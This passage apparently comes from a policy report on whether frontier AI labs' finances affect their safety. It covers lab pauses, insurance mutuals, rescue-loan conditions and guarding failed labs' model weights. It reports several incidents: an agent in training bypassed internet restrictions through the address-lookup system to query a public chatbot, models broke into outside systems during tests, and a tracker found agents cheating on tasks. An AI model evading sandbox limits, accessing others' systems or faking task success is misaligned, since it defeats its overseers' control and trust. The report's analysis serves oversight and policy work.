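Growth would also complicate the comparison. Cohn and Wardlaw note that fast-growing firms may have more injuries because their staff are new and overworked, and that growth uses up cash. Frontier labs have been growing much faster than the companies in any of these studies. If a lab had many incidents while it was burning cash, the cause might be its fast growth rather than a shortage of money.

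Inspectors worked in all of these industries, and inspection makes a difference. *OSHA saves lives and jobs* (Michaels, 2012) describes a study by researchers in California and at Harvard, in which injury claims fell by 9.4% over four years at businesses the government chose at random for inspection. Michaels ran the inspection agency and had an interest in the result, but random selection makes this study's design more reliable than that of any other study described here. Frontier labs face much lighter inspection than airlines or reactors do. Financial strain could therefore reduce their safety efforts more than it did in the industries that economists have studied, since fewer outsiders would notice the cuts.

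The victims differ too. Airlines lose customers after crashes, and companies where workers get hurt have to pay higher wages or lose staff. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a typical increase in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower market value. Outsiders harmed by an AI model can't punish the lab by buying less or asking for better pay.

People may try to avoid harming others even when they aren't legally liable. In a laboratory experiment by Vera Angelova, Olivier Armantier and colleagues, *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (2014), participants played firms that could pay to prevent accidents harming others. Many paid even when they owed nothing for the harm, and making them liable increased prevention much less than theory predicted. But the participants played for small sums and had no investors or rivals, so the experiment is weak evidence of what managers would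 do with billions of dollars at stake.

None of these studies tests whether firms have more physical accidents when they expect government help afterwards. The bank studies link guarantees to financial risk, and the others link shortage of money to accidents. If both findings apply to labs, a guarantee against commercial failure would encourage bigger bets on computing capacity but also relieve the shortage of money. The evidence from other industries doesn't show which effect would be larger.

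## What AI labs have done when money was tight or plentiful

Since early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused or delayed work for safety reasons at least six times, sometimes while losing money heavily and sometimes with more cash than ever. These cases are more direct evidence about AI labs than the behavior of banks or airlines. But they are weak evidence about how labs act in financial distress, because neither company has come close to running out of money. Despite its large losses, OpenAI had enough cash in September 2026 for at least two more years.

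### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

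A second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to question a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI abandoned that model and paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested its systems further. It resumed on 1 October and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, as IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reported.

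The pause lasted at most eleven days. At its average rate for 2026, OpenAI would have burned about $1.4 billion in that time, or roughly 1% of its cash. The pause itself probably cost less than that, since customers could still use OpenAI's products, but rivals could gain ground during it.

An incident prompted OpenAI's pause, so finance doesn't explain the timing, but it may explain why the company could afford to stop everything. A lab with a month of cash left might have fixed the gap and kept training. Caution also made commercial sense, because OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 and a second break-in so soon after the Hugging Face one could have been very expensive. In the Evans and Gilpatric model, firms take the most care when they fear an accident more than low profits, and OpenAI was probably in that position.

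On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt may have cost more than the training pause, because it held back a product customers would have paid for. It could explain why OpenAI's sales barely grew that autumn, but the poor reception of GPT-6.2 could explain that equally well.

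### Anthropic's delays

The best example of a lab taking care while it needed money dates from February 2025. Members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests and called the delay painful. The tests took almost a week and found the model less dangerous than the team had feared, according to a Bloomberg account in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

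Anthropic depended on investors at the time. In the first half of 2025 it had an operating loss of $2.14 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). Still, a week's delay is an easy precaution, and investors also have reason to fear a scandal just after they buy.

In 2026 Anthropic waited much longer, holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The software newsletter Tech Trenches quotes the remark in *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay otherwise very critical of him.

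On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

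Anthropic postponed one training run and put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. It kept selling its existing models, though some headlines, including Freedom Bunker's (*Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026), called these steps a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

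Other work at Anthropic was also speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. At that rate, if the company lost six weeks of a year, it would still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed.

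The proceeds of the record share sale eleven days earlier weren't a precondition for the delay. Before it had that money, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining for more than a month. It did expect the proceeds, though, and already had about $132 billion.

With that much money, Anthropic can easily afford a six-week delay. If the new model would raise its annualized revenue of $81 billion by 20%, the delay would cost about $1.9 billion in sales, less than 1% of what the company had after the share sale. A lab with the same sales but only $5 billion in hand would find the delay much harder to justify.

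Both of Anthropic's delays in 2026 were much longer than its delay in February 2025, when it had far less money. This fits the theory that a lab takes more care once precautions no longer threaten its survival. However, the latest delay, when Anthropic was richest, is so far shorter than the one for Mythos. Anthropic's models also became much more dangerous between 2025 and 2026, which alone could justify waiting longer.

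The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't verify the latest delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

### What a lab will do alone

Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference is a rough sign of how much competition limits what one lab will do alone, although he calls the 14 days an experiment.

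Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar case on the same day. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than lose control of it, and they asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. They argued that without shared standards, competition punishes caution. Tech Trenches notes that their post sets no threshold or timetable and names nobody to enforce the commitment.

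Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its next training run. This is the situation in the race models, where one lab's restraint achieves little if the others carry on.

Critics suspect that labs support shared rules out of financial self-interest. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said that regulating frontier labs lets the established companies write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker. Self-interest explains support for a law better than it explains a voluntary delay, which mostly hurts the lab that makes it. A law raises costs for rivals too, and a rich company can bear those costs more easily than a new one.

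### How Anthropic's share price reacted

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, closing at $106.45. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but there are other possible explanations.

Five weeks earlier, the prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the share price should already have reflected the delay's main cost. On 30 November the index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes, which forces funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7% that morning and says it can't tell how much of the rise came from the essay. Some investors may also have liked the idea of a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals.

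The rise is still some evidence that investors didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster, but it isn't evidence of how they would react to a year-long delay, or to the same announcement from a lab that needed to sell shares the following month.

### What the prospectus told investors about safety

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, and that rivals might not adopt similar measures. Anyone who buys the shares therefore can't reasonably complain that they weren't told about these risks.

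The prospectus also describes pressure in the other direction, warning that competition, the loss of senior staff or very fast growth could draw Anthropic away from its mission, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Anthropic's models might also improve too fast for the company to put adequate safeguards in place, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund more autonomous AI "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety", as quoted in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

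Risk factors list almost anything that could go wrong, because lawyers write them to protect a company from lawsuits. A warning that safety might cost revenue is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. The disclosure that it had delayed a training run is much better evidence, because it describes a past action.

Two of the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are directly relevant to safety incentives. Because many of the company's computing costs are fixed, slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default under its financing agreements. A delay that customers notice would have the same effect. The prospectus also warns that a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage Anthropic by reducing trust and prompting tougher regulation. Some of the benefit of each lab's precautions therefore goes to its rivals.

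In his newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company but made any further slowing depend on the whole industry. The prospectus also presents using AI to develop better AI as necessary to keep up with rivals. A month later, Amodei went somewhat further than this reading suggests by adopting the 14-day wait unilaterally.

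### Who could overrule Anthropic's caution

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects against shareholders' profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a single special share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

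Public shareholders therefore have almost no power to make Anthropic release a model sooner. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because shareholders have to trust the founders. Caution at Anthropic depends mainly on what the founders believe, since the structure allows a costly delay for safety but doesn't require one. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not one designed to oversee AI safety.

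Investors can still sell their shares. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less. The sale still raised a record amount, so any discount was too small to stop it. But a low share price could hurt the company later by making it more expensive to raise money and making shares less attractive as pay for staff.

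Anthropic's structure also offers much less protection from creditors. A lender or landlord doesn't need a vote to demand payment, and if Anthropic breached its financing terms, it might have to negotiate its spending with creditors who care mostly about being repaid. Studies of other industries suggest that lenders push companies to cut costs after such breaches. The trust and the founders' share would therefore protect safety spending less when Anthropic is short of money, even though that spending would need more protection then.

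### Clauses about less careful rivals

Several labs have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs before the lab trains or releases it. Some of these frameworks allow a lab to use weaker safeguards if its competitors do.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the other developer.

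Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have a similar clause. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping its promise to stop training a model if the required safeguards weren't ready and separating what it would do alone from what it thinks every lab should do. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society if only one lab adopted them.

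One reasonable argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, blocking the same help in another protects few people and loses the careful company customers. But the clauses also let financial trouble at one lab affect safety at others. If a lab close to default gambled by releasing a powerful model with weak safeguards, its solvent rivals could relax their safeguards too, even though their owners had no reason to gamble. OpenAI's conditions limit this effect, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

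As in the race models, a rescue that covered only commercial failure would ease this problem by giving the struggling lab less reason to gamble, but one that also covered accidents could make it worse.

### What staff have said about commercial pressure

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

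In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess a new model, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. The report appeared less than two weeks after the company announced a $40 billion investment, then the largest private funding round ever. If the people familiar with the tests were right, a lack of money did not cause the shorter tests.

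Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), he told the media that the leading labs were developing AI recklessly fast, and he put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A few days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he agreed that the industry had to slow down and warned that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". But he said Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".

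Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed that essay as marketing ahead of the share sale, though he takes Amodei's concerns at face value. Amodei had made much the same point in January 2026, when he wrote that the commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks" (quoted by Lockwood). This admission is more informative than his praise of his company's record because it goes against the company's interest.

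People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a lab's staff, and those who stay often own shares, which gives them a reason to play down problems. Still, these accounts point more to competition than to a shortage of cash. Coxon left Anthropic when it was richer than it had ever been, so a government guarantee would do little to relieve the pressure he described unless it also made labs less afraid of coming second.

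### Finances and outside safety scores

In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat on tasks, based on tests in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Finances of the company behind it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Heavy losses, but at least two years of cash |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Small operating loss and a record share sale |
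| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Very large profits |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Parent company held a very large share sale in June 2026 |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Very large profits |

OpenAI's model cheated least despite the company's losses, which suggests that losses don't make labs careless. Google's two models are even better evidence that finances don't determine the result. Their scores are 55 percentage points apart, more than the gap between OpenAI and xAI, even though the same company made both.

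The tracker also measures a kind of safety that customers pay for, since a business will soon notice if an agent only pretends to have fixed its software. A low score for cheating doesn't show that a lab has guarded against dangers its customers don't see, such as the theft of its models.

The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is broader. Expert reviewers grade companies on areas including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs that depended most on outside investors, thus scored better than Google and Meta, two of the world's most profitable companies. But the index relies heavily on what companies publish, so the grades partly reflect openness, and they predate the pauses and break-ins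 of 2026.

Those break-ins involved models from both rich and loss-making companies. Anthropic, Meta and Google, as well as OpenAI, disclosed between July and September 2026 that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Google reported its May incidents only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU. Counts of disclosed incidents therefore depend on companies reporting their own incidents, which was also a problem with the airlines' counts.

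### Why a handful of labs can't establish a cause

Suppose a researcher ranks four labs by financial strength and again by safety. Even if the two were unrelated, the rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. If the researcher could choose among four measures of finance, such as losses, cash, debts and the wealth of a parent company, and three measures of safety, there would be twelve possible comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one perfect match would be about 40%.

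The labs also differ in many ways besides money. Their founders disagree about the danger, their models use different training methods, and some have had more public failures. OpenAI paused after an incident, so its pause is better evidence of how incidents affect caution than of how finances do. A link between wealth and safety could also exist because safety made a lab richer. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and good staff help a company earn money.

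Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes constrained by circumstances in ways outsiders can't easily see. Amodei's general claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission is therefore hard to test without a list that also includes the times it chose the revenue.

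Researchers could get better evidence by following the same lab through a change in its finances that had nothing to do with safety, as Cohn and Wardlaw did for workplace injuries. If lenders suddenly withdrew from all AI companies, for example, researchers could check whether the labs with the least cash shortened their tests more than the others. They would need to know how many days each lab spent testing each model, how much computing power went to safety research, and which recommended delays managers rejected. A lab's own safety staff have most of this information, and outside evaluators with enough access could collect it before the lab runs short of money.

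## Insurance, conditions on aid and orderly failure

A government that refuses to rescue a lab's owners still has to decide who pays the victims of an accident and who looks after the lab's models. If it decides in advance, it has less reason to improvise a rescue later. Insurance mainly addresses accidents, bankruptcy planning mainly addresses commercial failure, and conditions on public aid could apply in either case.

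### Compulsory insurance through a mutual

Trout proposes a law requiring the few frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophes. Ordinary business policies probably cover most everyday AI failures, such as a coding error that costs a client money, but almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Under Trout's plan, each lab would carry about $2 billion or more of liability cover, and the insurer couldn't exclude infrastructure failures, biological weapons or the effects of widely used AI agents.

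A lab couldn't meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that it wholly owns and that insures nobody else. A captive has little reason to demand precautions that its parent doesn't want.

After talking with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He therefore wants the labs to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers that returns any surplus to them. If they didn't, the government could make ordinary insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which would cost the labs more. Even at 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.25% of Anthropic's annualized revenue.

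The mutual could inspect a lab before insuring it, charge more for weak security, and refuse cover until the lab fixed a fault. Suppose inspectors estimate that a lab has a 2% chance each year of causing at least $2 billion of insured damage, and that better protection of its model weights would halve that chance. Expected claims would fall from $40 million a year to $20 million, so the mutual could cut the premium by up to $20 million. Because all its members would benefit from fewer claims, the mutual could also pay for safety research that no single lab would fund.

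Insurance would be especially useful when a lab is short of money. An uninsured lab can skip a precaution to save cash and hope nothing goes wrong. If the law required labs to have insurance before releasing models, a lab that failed an inspection would lose revenue immediately.

A monopoly insurer could also misuse its power. Trout warns that it could limit claims by keeping industry practice lax, because courts applying a negligence rule tend to compare a firm's conduct with normal practice in its industry. He prefers strict liability, under which the insurer can reduce claims only by reducing harm. The mutual's members would also have some reason to make cover expensive for a new competitor, which is a good argument for letting a public regulator hear appeals.

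### Where the $20 billion limit comes from

The largest property and liability policies, held by companies such as airlines and nuclear operators, pay out at most a few billion dollars each. Some companies hold several, but Trout estimates that no company's combined coverage exceeds $20 billion.

This is an estimate of the cover that companies have managed to buy, not a fixed ceiling. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital, so a $20 billion loss would use less than 2% of it. But that capital also has to back the insurance on the country's homes, cars and businesses, and insurers don't like to risk much of it on a single event with no loss record.

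*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on insuring AI, proposes catastrophe bonds to raise more money for coverage. An investor might lend $1 billion at a high interest rate and lose the money if a defined catastrophe occurs. The bond's price would also indicate how likely investors think an AI disaster is. The price of a lab's ordinary debt doesn't isolate that risk, because it also reflects the chance of commercial failure. It would be hard to define the catastrophe clearly enough to avoid years in court over whether it had happened.

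### What nuclear insurance achieved

In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry it, directed claims to the reactor's operator, capped total liability, and had the government cover losses above the private insurance. Insurers responded by forming a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on the required liability cover. Since 1975, reactor operators have gradually taken over the government's role in providing the second layer of cover. After a serious accident at any plant, each operator would owe up to about $160 million per reactor it runs. There are more than ninety reactors, so the two layers together come to roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who paid for anything beyond that.

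The pool's inspectors visit each site, and badly run plants pay a surcharge. According to Trout, these surcharges correlate with the federal regulator's findings and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to inspect its own plants. An insurer can therefore tell careful operators from careless ones even when disasters are very rare. Whether the surcharges made plants safer is harder to show, because the regulator and the institute were inspecting the same plants.

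Trout also cites a 1981 study that used insurers' premiums to infer that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of operating one reactor. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. For a hundred reactors, those rates would mean one accident every four years and one every 200 years, respectively. A later review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the 1981 study came out two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have learned from an accident that happened after the government report.

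Trout's model for an AI mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which mostly covers its members' own losses, such as a damaged plant or the cost of replacement electricity. American Nuclear Insurers, which is owned by ordinary insurance companies, covers harm to outsiders. An AI mutual would cover harm to outsiders too, but the labs would own it. Reactor owners inspect one another strictly because they would share the cost of a ruined plant. Labs would be equally strict about harm to outsiders only if the law made them pay for it.

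In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout attributed the nuclear industry's successful self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust that all operators share, and a constant threat of government action. Frontier labs also share fragile public trust. But most American utilities had local monopolies when this system developed, so, unlike labs, they could help one another without losing customers.

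A law for AI should not copy Price-Anderson's cap on claims. Trout thinks a high cap would do little harm, because a lab's safety efforts probably stop responding to liability above some level of damage. That may be true of a lab whose owners have little to lose, but it is less likely for a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars, whose owners would risk far more than the insured amount without a cap.

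### Terrorism cover and unforeseen risks

Insurance premiums don't encourage safety if they don't reflect risk. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, so making a building harder to attack didn't lower its owner's premium. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion, then a record. Insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices, and O'Hare airport in Chicago paid over 275 times as much per dollar of cover as before.

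Congress then agreed, in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, to bear most of the insurers' losses above a certain amount. The government charges nothing for this in advance, though it can recover some of the money from policyholders afterwards. Trout finds some evidence that premiums now vary between sectors, but underwriters say they have little confidence in the models used to set them. A free public backstop for AI insurers would likewise keep cover available without giving labs any reason to be careful.

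Trout concludes from several cases that insurers price the dangers they have identified fairly well but miss others. In 2017 cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of premiums, even though the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion of insured losses. Life insurers, whose models include epidemics, came through the 2020 pandemic fairly well, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. An AI mutual would know to look for stolen weights and help with biological weapons. Trout would also require it to search systematically for dangers that nobody has yet identified.

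Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, have studied cyber insurance and doubt that insurers can price the risk at an individual lab. They expect premiums to depend on crude facts such as a company's size and the sectors it serves. Trout replies that even a crude premium makes a lab pay more as it deploys its models more widely, and that insurers can require specific protections, as cyber insurers require secure logins. But a premium based on size charges careful and careless labs of the same size the same amount, so most of the benefit would have to come from the inspections. Labs are harder to inspect than reactors, because a reactor's design stays much the same for decades and labs release new models every few months.

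### Harm that no insurer could pay for

Insurance cover of $2 billion would do little to prevent the largest disasters. In the earlier example, a $3 billion precaution cuts the chance of a $1,000 billion accident from 2% to 1%. This would reduce the insurer's expected claims by only $20 million, or by $200 million if the cover were $20 billion. A premium discount of either size would not persuade a lab to spend $3 billion. The mutual could still insist on the precaution, but its members would be voting to spend far more than they saved.

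*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that if an accident would bankrupt the lab responsible, the rest of the industry should pay the remaining claims. Suppose a lab with $130 billion causes $300 billion of damage and four other labs share the rest. Each would owe $42.5 billion, which Google could afford but a smaller lab probably couldn't, so one accident might bankrupt several companies. Capping each lab's contribution would avoid this. Five labs owing up to $4 billion each would supply up to $20 billion, more than the nuclear industry's two layers. Every lab would also have a reason to report a rival's dangerous practices.

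Trout has also proposed that the government charge labs a premium for catastrophes that no private insurer will cover. In the example, it would charge $20 billion for releasing the model without the precaution and $10 billion with it, so the lab would take the precaution to save $10 billion. But nobody knows the true probability of a catastrophe. If the probability without the precaution were 0.02% instead of 2%, the correct charge would be $0.2 billion instead of $20 billion. Trout thinks prediction markets might eventually help set such prices but says they need much more work. Until then, direct safety rules are a better tool for the largest risks, and insurance is a useful addition for smaller ones.

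### Conditions on public money

If a government helps a lab, the terms determine how much the help weakens incentives. The most important condition is that the owners lose first. Before it lends anything, the government could cancel the old shares or take new ones worth nearly the whole company. Lenders should also bear part of the loss, for example by exchanging some of their debt for shares, so that they still have a reason to monitor the next lab they lend to.

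Requiring senior executives to leave also makes a rescue less attractive to the people who decide how much risk a lab takes. General Motors' chief executive lost his job under such a condition. At a lab, the condition should exempt the people who run security and safety, because they know where the weights are and what the safeguards block.

A lab in financial trouble will be tempted to save money on precautions, and studies of other industries suggest that ordinary creditors often encourage such cuts. A public lender could instead require a minimum number of safety staff and a minimum amount of computing power for safety research. It could pay out the loan monthly and stop if the lab fell below either minimum. Banks approved for aid in 2008 improved the ratios that regulators watched while taking more risk elsewhere, so the lender should change its tests from time to time.

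Harsh terms may lead managers who expect to lose their jobs to put off asking for help until the cash has nearly gone. That delay could be harmful, since distressed airlines gave their worst service in the period before bankruptcy. The government could reduce this problem by requiring a lab to notify it when cash falls below, say, nine months of committed payments. It should also publish its terms before any lab is in trouble, because officials negotiating over a weekend are likely to concede too much.

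### Using the White House accord

The audit conditions could build on a short accord on the safety of frontier models, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

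The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. CNA reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027.

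The terms of a rescue loan could fill these gaps. They could let the government choose the auditor, receive the reports directly and treat an uncorrected serious fault as a default. This would be easier if the companies had already built an audit system, because the government would not have to invent one in a crisis.

A veto over dangerous releases would go well beyond current policy. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not authorize licensing or preclearance, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). But a lab could accept a veto as a condition of a loan, much as Chrysler let a federal board veto its large contracts.

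The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, before models are released. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. A veto, by contrast, would hold the model back until officials approved it, so they would need enough staff to avoid delays that could ruin the company they were trying to save. These officials should also be independent of whoever manages the government's loan or shares, because a delay would reduce the value of both.

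A lab might try to escape its conditions. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, warns that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a lab facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. After 2008, several large American banks repaid their public capital early, partly to free themselves from limits on executive pay. A loan to a lab should therefore keep the audits and the veto in force for a fixed number of years, even if the lab repays early. *Who Can Say No?* also recommends that investors, insurers and cloud providers require supervision before they do business with a lab, but concludes that lasting oversight of unwilling labs will need legislation.

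### Selling a failed lab's models

If the government lets a lab fail, its model weights will be among the most valuable things its creditors can sell. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell property "free and clear", so that the buyer doesn't inherit the seller's debts. A judge has to approve the sale, but mainly considers whether the price and process are fair to creditors, and doesn't have to check whether the buyer can protect a dangerous model from theft. Weights are also easy to copy, so a trustee could raise more money by licensing them to several buyers, each of which would be another target for thieves.

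A federal committee can review a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but a sale to an American buyer with poor security would not face this review. Congress could close this gap by requiring an independent report on any sale of frontier model weights. Bankruptcy law already has a model for this. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the court appointed an ombudsman to examine what a sale would mean for customers' data.

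A buyer might also get the weights without everything it needs to use them. Labs rely on licences for data, software and patents, and a company often can't transfer a non-exclusive licence without the owner's consent, as Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains. Courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company needs consent even to keep such a licence. The federal circuits that include Delaware and California require it. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware and have their headquarters in California, so the stricter rule would probably apply to them unless they could file elsewhere. A licensor could then demand a high price for letting the lab reorganize.

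Lawyers have almost no cases to guide them. The 2025 bankruptcy of the start-up Builder.ai mostly concerned alleged fraud, according to Morgan Lewis. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* predicts a wave of failures among small AI companies, which may settle some of these questions before they arise at a frontier lab.

### Who would guard the weights and run the models

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every policy it examined committed the developer to protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft. A lab in liquidation may have no staff left to protect them, and its creditors may object to paying for security. In 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon sites contaminated with toxic oil in breach of state laws protecting public health. A judge might apply the same principle to model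 weights, but only if a law already required somebody to guard them.

A leak of model weights would be permanent. The developer couldn't shut down the systems that other people build with the leaked weights, according to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025).

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are experienced custodians and may already store the model's weights, but each could also be a creditor, a competitor or a bidder. One of the Energy Department's national laboratories would have long experience of guarding nuclear secrets and no commercial interest. The public would need some assurance that the government was only storing the model, so the court should forbid the custodian to run it without permission.

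Switching off a deployed model can also do harm. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on responding to incidents with frontier models, warns that withdrawing a model can break other companies' products that depend on it. It recommends offering customers a substitute, such as an earlier model, especially where safety depends on the service. A hospital, for example, would need some weeks to test the replacement. Until then, somebody would have to keep monitoring the original model for misuse and fixing security flaws, since a model running unsupervised could be more dangerous than one that is shut down.

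The cost is manageable. Anthropic spent at most $2.4 billion serving its customers in the first half of 2026, so three months of service would have cost up to $1.2 billion. Keeping 300 security and safety staff for six months at $2 million a year each would cost another $300 million. The $1.5 billion total is about 0.6% of what Anthropic had after its share sale, and customers' payments during the three months would cover much of it. A lab would have to put the money in a separate trust while it was financially healthy, because creditors could otherwise claim it in a bankruptcy.

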